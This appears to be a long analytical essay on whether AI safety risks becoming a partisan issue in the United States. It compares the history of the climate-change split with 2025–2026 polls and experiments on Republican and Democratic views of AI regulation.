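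He supports this with three comparisons, all in AI Impacts' first instalment of the report. One compares the environment with other issues. In a 2023 Gallup poll on 24 issues, the choice between environmental protection and energy development tied with health care for the widest partisan gap, and three of the five widest gaps concerned the environment. Pew asked people that year whether each of 21 goals should be a top priority for the government. The partisan gap was 47 points for protecting the environment and 46 for climate change, about ten points wider than for any other goal. A general rise in partisanship would not explain why the environment stands out.

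In 2021, Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. It found no significant gap between the left and the right in seven of them, including France, Japan and South Korea. The US gap was almost twice as wide as the next widest. People in France and South Korea report political conflict about as strong as Americans do, so a bitterly divided country does not have to divide over the climate. But the survey did not compare political parties, and someone could refuse to change how they live and work and still support regulation.

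Ideology alone cannot explain why the Republican Party reversed its position on the environment between the 1980s and the 2000s. Republicans already wanted smaller government under Reagan, and the party's principles changed little over that period.

These comparisons are good evidence that the split was avoidable somewhere, but weaker evidence that environmentalists could have avoided it in the United States. Critics of the report object that it offers little evidence of Republicans who wanted to work with environmental groups and found the groups uninterested. In addition, Gore and Clinton made most of the decisions that the report blames for the split, and environmental groups could not have vetoed them.

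In the 2000s, climate policy had prominent Republican allies. Senator John McCain, who became the party's presidential candidate in 2008, co-sponsored a national cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced a similar system in California. The partisan gap on climate change continued to widen, so a few allies were not enough at that stage, though they might have achieved more before the party had taken a side.

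### Industry, ideology and sorting

Fossil fuel companies would have lost much of their business if emissions were cut sharply, whoever proposed the cuts. They had the money and motive to find defenders in politics, and Republicans were the obvious choice because they were friendlier to business and represented more of the states that produce oil. This would explain why the conflict began in the 1990s, when proposals first seriously threatened the industry's income. It also weakens the comparison between countries. Of the seven without a significant gap, only Britain was a large producer of oil and gas, and the others imported nearly all of theirs.

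A related explanation is that Republicans supported environmental agreements while they were cheap. Only a few chemical companies made the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol, and they could sell substitutes. The 1992 convention set no binding limits on emissions. The BTU tax and Kyoto, by contrast, would have raised energy costs for nearly everyone. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff suspected that early agreement on state AI laws was similarly shallow. However, the party did not reject every expensive rule. In 1990, George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that imposed substantial costs on coal-burning power stations, and most Republicans in Congress voted for them.

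The parties may also have divided over the environment because they were moving apart on many issues. Conservatives were leaving the Democratic Party and liberals were leaving the Republican Party. Political scientists call this process sorting, and it can widen a partisan gap even if nobody changes their mind about the climate. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011) describes the climate split as closely tied to this broader polarization.

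Votes in Congress fit this explanation better than Heninger's. He describes an abrupt change in the early 1990s, after decades in which Republicans were only somewhat more likely to oppose environmental bills. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* used the scores that the League of Conservation Voters gave members of Congress between about 1970 and 2016, and found instead that the influence of party had grown continuously since the late 1970s. If so, the parties in Congress were already drifting apart on the environment while their voters were converging, and the Montreal Protocol was an exception to that trend.

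Sorting probably explains some of the gap, but not why the environment became more divisive than other subjects. The industry's interests explain that better, and they are compatible with Heninger's account, because the companies still needed a party willing to defend them. Gore's prominence and the failed tax may have made Republicans more willing to do so. It is impossible to know from one country's history how much difference this made.

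### Did Democrats' support repel Republican voters?

Most accounts of the split attribute Republican voters' views to Republican leaders and their allies. Dunlap argued in a 2008 Gallup essay that a conservative campaign against Gore and other advocates first persuaded Republican leaders, and that ordinary Republicans then followed them. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argued that Democratic leaders had at least as much influence, because their support for climate science drove Republicans away from it.

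Merkley and Stecula used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They used software to track which party's politicians appeared in climate news and what positions they took. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats became more prominent in the coverage, as one would expect if Democrats' statements caused the rise. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans also reported more sceptical views after learning that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science.

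The Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, by the same two researchers, found that the share of climate coverage mentioning politicians rose from about a quarter around the time of Kyoto to over half in 2014. Between 90% and 100% of Democrats' messages since the 1990s supported climate science or climate policy. Republicans' messages were fewer and less consistent. Under 20% of them cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency, while over 40% were hostile to the science or to climate policy in Barack Obama's second term. In 2007, when about 75% of Republicans viewed Gore unfavourably, he featured in nearly a quarter of network broadcasts and more than half of Fox News stories about the climate.

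Organised climate denial was less visible. It appeared in at most 25% of news articles on the climate between 1984 and 2014, and industry groups expressed it in only 16% of their messages, mostly around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. Merkley and Stecula conclude that most voters rarely heard it, but they accept that it may have influenced Republican politicians. That possibility matters a lot for explaining why the party's leaders became hostile.

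The evidence that Democrats' support caused a backlash is suggestive but not conclusive. The events that led politicians to speak about the climate may also have moved public opinion directly. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that what members talked about followed news stories and outside events. The participants in the experiment also answered after years of partisan conflict over the climate. In the 2023 experiment on China, an issue on which the parties agreed, Biden's warning did not repel Republicans. Support from the other party's leaders may therefore repel voters mainly once they know that their own leaders disagree.

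*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), by Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, combined many polls into a quarterly index of overall public concern from 2002 to 2010 and tested what moved it. It did not examine the gap between the parties. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the strongest influences were Democrats' statements in favour of action, Republicans' votes against environmental bills, unemployment, economic growth and the number of times The New York Times mentioned *An Inconvenient Truth*. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little. When two of the three researchers extended the data to 2013, politicians' signals and the economy still mattered, but so did the weather and advocacy groups' efforts.

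The index was between about 41 and 45 until 2005, then rose to about 53 in the third quarter of 2007. Gore was at his most prominent during that rise, which is some evidence against the idea that he did the cause more harm than good. But Republicans in Congress were also casting fewer votes against environmental bills at the time. Democrats' statements can make some Republicans more sceptical and still raise concern overall, if they persuade more people than they put off. Both versions of the analysis rely on only a few dozen quarters of data, so their ranking of the causes is tentative.

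Conservatives' doubts come from politicians on some scientific issues but not others. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. The likely reason is that doubts about evolution come from religious belief, which people usually acquire in childhood. Few voters are as attached to a view about advanced AI, so in this respect AI safety is more like climate change than evolution.

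The choice of messenger can also help a cause. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland gave 1,850 people an appeal about the dangers of climate change, attributed to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Attributing it to Republican or military leaders could make it more persuasive.

### Whether a mass movement was to blame

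The environmental movement had a mass base long before the partisan split, and more than two decades of public mobilisation did not turn Republicans against it. Heninger's *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, published by AI Impacts, describes how the movement won over majorities in both parties and secured major laws between the 1960s and the 1980s.

Organised crowds also played little part in the events that did divide the parties. The Clinton administration designed the BTU tax, diplomats negotiated Kyoto, and companies paid for much of the opposition. *An Inconvenient Truth* inspired many new climate activists, most of them Democrats, but by then Republicans had been running against climate policy for more than a decade. Politicians adopted climate change as an issue before a large movement grew up around it, whereas in the warning about AI safety, a movement first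 makes an issue more salient and a party then adopts it.

Movements still bear some responsibility. Environmental groups chose to endorse Clinton and Gore and to present many of their existing aims as climate policy. Publicity also helped spread the split. The 1997 campaign drew attention to a dispute between leaders, which moved strong supporters of the two parties in opposite directions. Merkley and Stecula write that "there is often a trade-off between salience and politicization". A mass movement for AI safety would also raise salience, and it could not prevent a politician whom Republicans dislike from becoming its best-known voice.

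Heninger advises activists to build alliances in both parties, to keep doing so even after a split has begun, and to stay out of unrelated controversies. He also recommends local campaigns, where party lines are weaker, and warns against backing badly drafted bills that are likely to fail. He thinks AI safety has a good deal of undeveloped public support and that advocates should try to build on it with as wide a range of people as possible. He does not share the conclusion of people who cite the climate case as a reason to work only with insiders. Working with insiders also does not in itself prevent a partisan split, since the alliance with Gore began in congressional hearings.

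In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Brulle and Jenkins argue that educating people will not overcome powerful economic interests and that "political conflicts are ultimately resolved through mobilization and activism". Their data support the claim about education better than the claim about activism, because they use an index of public concern, which does not measure votes in Congress or laws. However, if the fossil fuel industry would have fought climate policy anyway, staying quiet would have left the industry without an organised opponent.

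### What the split did to environmental policy

Heninger finds little sign that partisan conflict has helped the environmental cause, although some people think such conflict helps an issue by making it newsworthy. In 1990, over 70% of both parties' supporters wanted more environmental spending, and overall support declined over the next 20 years as Republicans changed their minds. On four Gallup questions about global warming, overall agreement was roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. More recent figures fit slightly better with the view that conflict helps. In 2026, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming, compared with 25% in 2011, but the increase came from Democrats and independents. Among Republicans, the share fell to a record low of 6%.

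Heninger counted major environmental laws and amendments in each presidential term since 1945 to measure the effect on legislation. Congress passed far more of them between the 1960s and the 1980s than before or since. Treaties follow the same pattern. The Senate approved four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, and the UN climate convention in 1992. Between 1989 and 2001, the United States signed four others, including the Kyoto Protocol, that the Senate never ratified.

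The count of laws probably exaggerates the damage. A country needs to pass its basic laws on air and water only once, so some slowdown was likely after the 1980s regardless of how the parties behaved. Heninger also started from official lists of environmental statutes, including those the Environmental Protection Agency administers, and such lists do not reliably include measures that Congress passes as tax or spending policy. The largest federal climate law so far, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, consisted mostly of tax credits and subsidies, and Democrats passed it without any Republican votes. A party committed to a cause can therefore pass a major law alone, at least when the law fits the rules for budget bills, although Republicans have since repealed parts of this one.

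Presidents have repeatedly reversed their predecessors' climate decisions. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush abandoned it. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. These reversals are the clearest harm from the partisan split, because companies and foreign governments cannot rely on a policy that may last only four years.

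Even so, the climate might not have fared better without Gore. If he had never taken up the issue, both parties might have agreed to do very little about it. He also came within a few hundred Florida votes of winning the presidency in 2000, and if he had won, the alliance with Democrats might have looked like a good decision.

Another objection is that the American split did less harm than people assume, because other countries made progress on climate policy, and solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap enough to spread without much federal support. This is reasonable for climate but less reassuring for AI. American companies build the most capable models, so foreign laws are a weaker substitute for federal ones. Clean energy also came to appeal to buyers who didn't care about emissions, but companies may never find safety measures as appealing if those measures slow them down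 or raise their costs.

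## How far Republicans and Democrats agree about AI

Republicans and Democrats disagree much less about AI than about climate change, but the gap varies by question. In polls from 2025 and 2026, the partisan gap is close to zero on some safety rules and more than 20 points on whether the government has done enough.

### Worry about AI in general

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected the idea. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans chose "too fast". The parties agreed more about the central aim of AI safety. About 8 in 10 adults, including most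 supporters of each party, thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

The gap on a similar question had been much smaller four months earlier. Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Republican leaders came out against a slowdown between the two polls, and the comparison gives some reason to suspect that Republicans became less worried. But different organisations ran the polls, with different methods and wording, so a repeat of either poll by the same organisation would be much better evidence.

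Many Americans take even the most extreme risks seriously. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a September 2026 Politico poll said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, although only 38% were very concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may therefore be thinking of criminals or hostile governments rather than of losing control of the technology.

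The gap also varies with the kind of harm. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. In it, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, a gap of 5 points. The gap was 9 points on privacy and on children's safety online, 16 on jobs and 21 on the environment. Democrats and Republicans seem to differ most about AI's effects on subjects that already divided the parties.

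### Support for particular rules

Republicans and Democrats agree most closely on specific rules. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. In the survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported a government test of AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring. Slightly more Republicans than Democrats also supported government audits of such programs (82% to 78%) and making companies disclose how they trained them (77% to 76%). Slightly more Democrats supported a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control (77% to 75%).

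Before giving their views, participants read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. More of them, between 77% and 84%, found the arguments in favour convincing. Participants thus supported the proposals even after reading objections. But in a real dispute, they would also learn which party's leaders were making each argument.

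The same programme has found agreement on many issues that divide Congress. In 2026 it surveyed over 40,000 people nationally and in competitive states and districts. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties agreed on most of the policies in all 14 subject areas, including energy and the environment. The researchers had chosen policies that had bipartisan support in earlier surveys, so the results cannot show how common such agreement is. Nationally, 91% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans supported foreign aid for environmental protection, including a transition to cleaner energy. Such agreement has not stopped the parties from fighting over the climate, and by itself it does little to protect AI safety from becoming a partisan issue.

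The AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 72% of voters in each party supported a bill to require safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems. 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". The institute's report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible".

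That is too strong, partly because the sample is small. The margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample. About a third of the voters belonged to each party, so the margin is about 7 points for either party alone and about 10 for the gap between them (7 × √2). These margins are somewhat smaller on questions where most people agree. The parties could therefore differ by several points even if the poll found no gap.

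Some questions also made agreement easy. In one, people read that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure that somebody addressed it, then said whether they agreed. In others, the alternative to safety rules was "no regulation", under which only the users of AI would be responsible for illegal activity. Few people in either party want no regulation. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in May, found that only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow.

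The parties divide more over stronger measures. In the institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety measures to no regulation. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, 73% of Democrats but only 56% of Republicans chose the ban, so the gap grew from 5 points to 17. Polls about testing will therefore overstate Republican support for the main demand of a movement that campaigns for a pause.

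Republicans can be more supportive than Democrats of measures that sound like national defence. In the same survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported limits on sharing AI technology with China, Russia and other adversaries. Republicans were also more likely, by 65% to 56%, to support safety testing that the government was already doing with AI companies to find national security risks. But when asked whether review should be required or voluntary, 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose required. Either of the last two gaps could be due to chance, but the reversal between them is harder to dismiss because the same people answered both questions.

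Annenberg asked more broadly whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little". The 22-point gap is well outside the margin of error, but it probably overstates the disagreement about rules. A Democrat may say "too little" partly out of dislike for the administration in office, and a Republican may be reluctant to criticise it.

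### Falling behind China

Republican leaders argued in September that a slowdown would let China win the AI race. Republicans and Democrats already differed on how much that race matters. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI.

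In both parties, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. Among Democrats, 43% chose China and 9% the United States, compared with 30% and 17% among Republicans. About a third of each party weren't sure. Many people who want the United States to lead therefore don't think it does.

People give very different answers about weighing AI safety against speed depending on how plainly the question states that slowing down could mean falling behind. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with no mention of a rival. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Although the question mentioned China, voters could choose caution without accepting that the country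 would lose its lead. When Politico asked in September whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, respondents were split, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research ran on 3–7 April. Forced to choose, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might cede the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, majorities of both parties preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Republican support may have fallen between the two surveys, but the question also changed.

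The AI Policy Institute's results suggest how much this kind of trade-off widens the gap. In one question, worded to include the aim of staying ahead of foreign competitors, respondents chose between active government review of advanced models and helping American companies develop AI quickly. Majorities of both Democrats (74%) and Republicans (62%) preferred review, but the gap was 12 points, compared with none on the testing bill. In another, respondents weighed working with other countries towards shared safety standards against the argument that China would carry on without restrictions. Support for cooperation was lower, at 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans.

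Republicans who worry about China may still worry about AI, but they give more weight than Democrats do to the risk that regulating AI would let China get ahead. Advocates could try to reduce that risk, for example by proposing rules that also bind China or tighter controls on exports to it. This would probably do more to change these Republicans' minds than repeating that AI is dangerous.

### How AI compares with climate change

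The closest match to Annenberg's question about AI regulation is Pew's question about whether the federal government should do more about the climate. People judge the government's efforts in both, so loyalty to the president probably affects both sets of answers similarly. In 2026, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 56 points on climate and 22 on AI.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
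|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 points |
| Require safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 72% | 72% | 0 points |
| Government review rather than faster development (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 74% | 62% | 12 points |
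| A temporary ban rather than no regulation (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 73% | 56% | 17 points |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34% | 54% | 20 points |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| The government should do more about the climate (Pew, March 2026) | 87% | 31% | 56 points |

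Most Republicans and most Democrats agree on most of these questions about AI, even where the gap between the parties is wide. For example, more than half of Republicans think the government has done too little about AI. On climate, by contrast, most Republicans oppose what most Democrats want.

The figures for AI regulation now look much like those for climate change in 2001. Gallup found then that 52% of Republicans thought human activity was the main cause of global warming, with a gap of 20 points between the parties. The questions measure different things, and AI may not follow the same course, but the present agreement resembles an early stage of the climate split about as closely as it resembles lasting consensus.

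### Whether the agreement is stable

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of all adults who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It has barely changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026.

The total held steady while the parties moved in opposite directions. In 2021, Republicans were more worried than Democrats by about 15 points, according to Tech Brew (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50%. The gap shrank from about 13 points in 2023 to 1 in 2025. But Pew may have surveyed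 the parties in 2025 just as their levels of concern crossed, in which case the near-perfect agreement would not last.

Democrats have also become more likely than Republicans to distrust AI companies. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans felt that way, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The overall share was 59% in both years. The partisan gap in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI reversed more sharply after the presidency changed hands. Republicans went from being 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt that ability to being 13 points less likely.

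Support for rules has been steadier, although the available comparisons cover shorter periods. The Program for Public Consultation found that overall support for its proposals to test and audit AI changed by no more than 2 points between March 2024 and August 2025. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, the share who said "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22, a change too small to be meaningful in a survey of that size.

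Local US policymakers from the two parties moved closer together on AI regulation between 2022 and 2023, even as the release of ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed them in both years and found that Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently, but Republican support grew into a majority. However, the second survey came before the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so national leaders had given these officials little reason to treat AI rules as a partisan matter.

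Overall concern about AI has been stable since 2023, but its distribution between the parties has changed, so calling it "unusually stable" is inaccurate. Support for particular rules may be more durable, but two or three years of data are not enough to tell.

### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

Voters can share a general worry about AI while disagreeing about what it will do to the economy. The political scientist Sophie Borwein and four co-authors asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, jobs and product quality, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers instead of by traits such as age or income. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

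Researchers found four groups with distinct beliefs about AI. Some people expected AI to assist workers and bring consumers cheaper and better products. Others expected companies to replace workers to save money, and thought consumers would be harmed too. People who saw AI as a threat tended to favour policies that would delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on certain systems. The optimists preferred to help workers adapt through education, retraining or financial support. These beliefs lined up with people's existing political preferences, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

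The study is evidence of a weak point in the agreement, but it covered the economy, not catastrophic risk. Someone who expects AI to raise wages can still want the government to check whether a model could help build a biological weapon. And because the study surveyed people only once, it cannot show whether voters' beliefs about AI came from their party or from something else that also shapes their politics, such as their views on markets. The danger for AI safety is that voters come to see its rules as one side's answer to job losses, which would spread the division over the economy to safety.

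### Why agreement may not survive attention

Most people have rarely had reason to think about rules for advanced AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue than it was in June 2026. While the issue gets little attention, a testing requirement sounds like ordinary caution, and a voter can approve of it without considering what it would cost or who opposes it. Once the issue is prominent, opponents have reason to spend money explaining the cost, and leaders have reason to take sides. In Zaller's model, this is when attentive voters learn their party's position.

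The Annenberg Public Policy Center suggests that AI is less polarized partly because it is new and the parties have no established positions. In early 2026 it asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. AI regulation had the smallest partisan gap, but that gap was still 65 points (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Voters who broadly agree about rules can evidently still disagree widely when a question mentions politicians.

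Individual answers also change more than the totals do. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers on AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. Some of that instability comes from people reading or answering carelessly, but it also suggests that many opinions are not firmly held.

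Politicians face little pressure to act on an opinion that voters in both parties share if few people vote on it. Large majorities of both parties have long supported background checks on private gun sales, but a bill to require them failed in the Senate in 2013, when most Republicans voted against it. A Republican senator who opposes AI testing similarly risks little if the Republicans who favour testing choose their candidates for other reasons. If few people vote on AI, voters in both parties may go on agreeing about it, but their leaders may also be able to ignore them.

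Opinion can also shift quickly without dividing the parties. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap narrowed slightly, from 18 points to 15. Data centers had become a prominent local dispute, with drawbacks that residents could see. Voters have a much harder time observing the risk of losing control of AI, so they depend more on what other people tell them about it.

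## Whether party leaders are already moving opinion on AI

Since 2024 the two parties' leaders have moved towards opposed positions on AI, and their voters have done the same on some questions. The leaders may have caused part of the shift among voters, but the evidence for that is weak. Other explanations fit the polls about as well, and the experiments have mostly tested arguments about AI rather than party endorsements.

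### Statements from a politician without a party

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the US election. They randomly assigned most respondents to read one of three short statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician.

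The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. A comparison group of 3,304 people read no statement.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that made the same arguments as the statements. In the comparison group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement moved those figures.

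| Statement | Wants intervention, all countries | Wants intervention, US | Willing to sign, all countries | Willing to sign, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 (not significant) | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +0.8 (not significant) | +2.4 (not significant) |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true of only two of the three statements. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what a safety campaign would say, had no clear effect on willingness to sign, though it raised demand for intervention the most. It raised willingness by 6.7 points among people over 65, but the researchers examined many subgroups, and a few such results will arise by chance.

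Fewer people would sign the pessimistic petition after the optimistic statement, and fewer would sign the optimistic petition after the balanced one. In the United States, however, both statements mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, by 5.2 points after the optimistic statement and 4.4 after the balanced one. A politician who reassures voters about AI, or who stresses both sides, may therefore make them less willing to campaign for protection from it.

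About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only 320 people, about 3% of the sample, signed on Change.org. Of these, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to survey answers, so they could not tell whether any of the statements changed how many people actually signed.

The effects on policy views also seem to have been brief. About two months later, 2,991 of the participants took a second survey, and those who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government came between the two surveys, and may have mattered more to participants than the short statements they had read in the autumn.

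Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization, but they don't mean polarization between parties. Their index is:

4 × share on the optimistic side × share on the pessimistic side

The index equals 1 when people divide evenly between the two sides and 0 when one side has no supporters. It fell after the optimistic and balanced statements and rose very slightly after the pessimistic one. It would fall if people on both sides moved to the balanced petition, whichever party they supported.

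The experiment cannot show whether voters follow party leaders on AI, because the politician had no party. About 84% of participants thought the survey had no political slant, and the rest were as likely to call it left-wing as right-wing. The statements were about jobs and wages, so the results may not apply to warnings about losing control of AI. Because the comparison group read nothing, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing them from a politician.

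The experiment suggests that warnings about AI don't by themselves divide people by ideology. Left-wing and right-wing participants reacted in much the same way. Zaller's model would predict this, because the statements gave them little idea which side the politician was on.

### Experiments that name a party or change the messenger

A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption, came closer to testing party labels. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, questioned almost 6,200 Americans, most of them in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Each participant considered a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Participants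 said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties with their own voters. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-leaning voters turned against Republican candidates who supported limiting state laws, although Trump supports this too. In the states where he did worst, Republican-leaning voters favoured such candidates.

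This suggests that a Republican label does not make preemption popular with Republicans everywhere. But the experiment measured how a policy changes people's view of a candidate, whereas the warning about a mass movement depends on how a politician's support changes people's view of a policy. Toscano and Stone also advise treating what people say about changing their vote "with a grain of salt".

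*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) uses a more suitable design. Mitts and Raviv analysed US news coverage of AI and what prominent figures said about it. They then ran an experiment on a representative US sample, randomly varying both the message and its source and measuring support for regulation, so that the effect of an argument can be separated from the effect of who makes it. The messages covered racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models. The abstract gives no results.

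In a newer trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) planned to have 600 to 800 people think about their economic group, their cultural group or neither before answering questions on AI policy and dividing $100 among four organisations. Wang does not mention parties. The trial was due to finish on 1 November 2026 and has no reported results.

There seems to be no published experiment that attaches party labels to a proposal for preventing catastrophic harm from AI. The claim that Republican voters would reject such a proposal because Democrats support it therefore rests on experiments about other issues.

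### Polls that name Trump

Several polls have told respondents that Trump or his party was behind an AI policy. The most detailed is *National AI Toplines*, a survey of 2,257 likely voters by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. It ran on 24–25 November 2025, when Republicans in Congress were trying to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

Given a description of the preemption bill that named no sponsor, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, a gap of 10 points. A later question included the information that Republicans wanted preemption in the defence bill and Democrats opposed this, along with each party's argument. On that question, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans sided against preemption, a gap of 33 points.

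The party labels are not the only possible cause of the difference, because the later question also mentioned the defence bill, national security and innovation. The gap was already 23 points on another question, which named no party and asked whether states should be free to go beyond a national standard. Since everyone saw the same wording of each question, the poll cannot show how much the labels added.

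Demand Progress asked only Democrats the questions that named Trump as the bill's main sponsor, so the poll could not show how Republicans respond to his name, which matters more for predicting a Republican backlash. Of the Democrats, 70% wanted their leaders in Congress to oppose the bill, while 57% had backed state laws when no sponsor was named. One would expect this difference if Trump's name put them off, but someone can want party leaders to fight Trump over a bill without having changed their mind about it.

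Trump's involvement in a safety measure may do little to reduce public support for it. In May 2026, before he signed an order on federal oversight of AI companies, the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about White House vetting of new AI models. Mitchell (2026), in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans*, reports that 82% of voters were in favour and 4% against, with majority support in both parties. The prospect of a Republican president carrying out the vetting evidently did not lead most Democrats to reject it. But the pollsters did not ask a second group about vetting by an unnamed agency, so the president's involvement may still have raised or lowered support.

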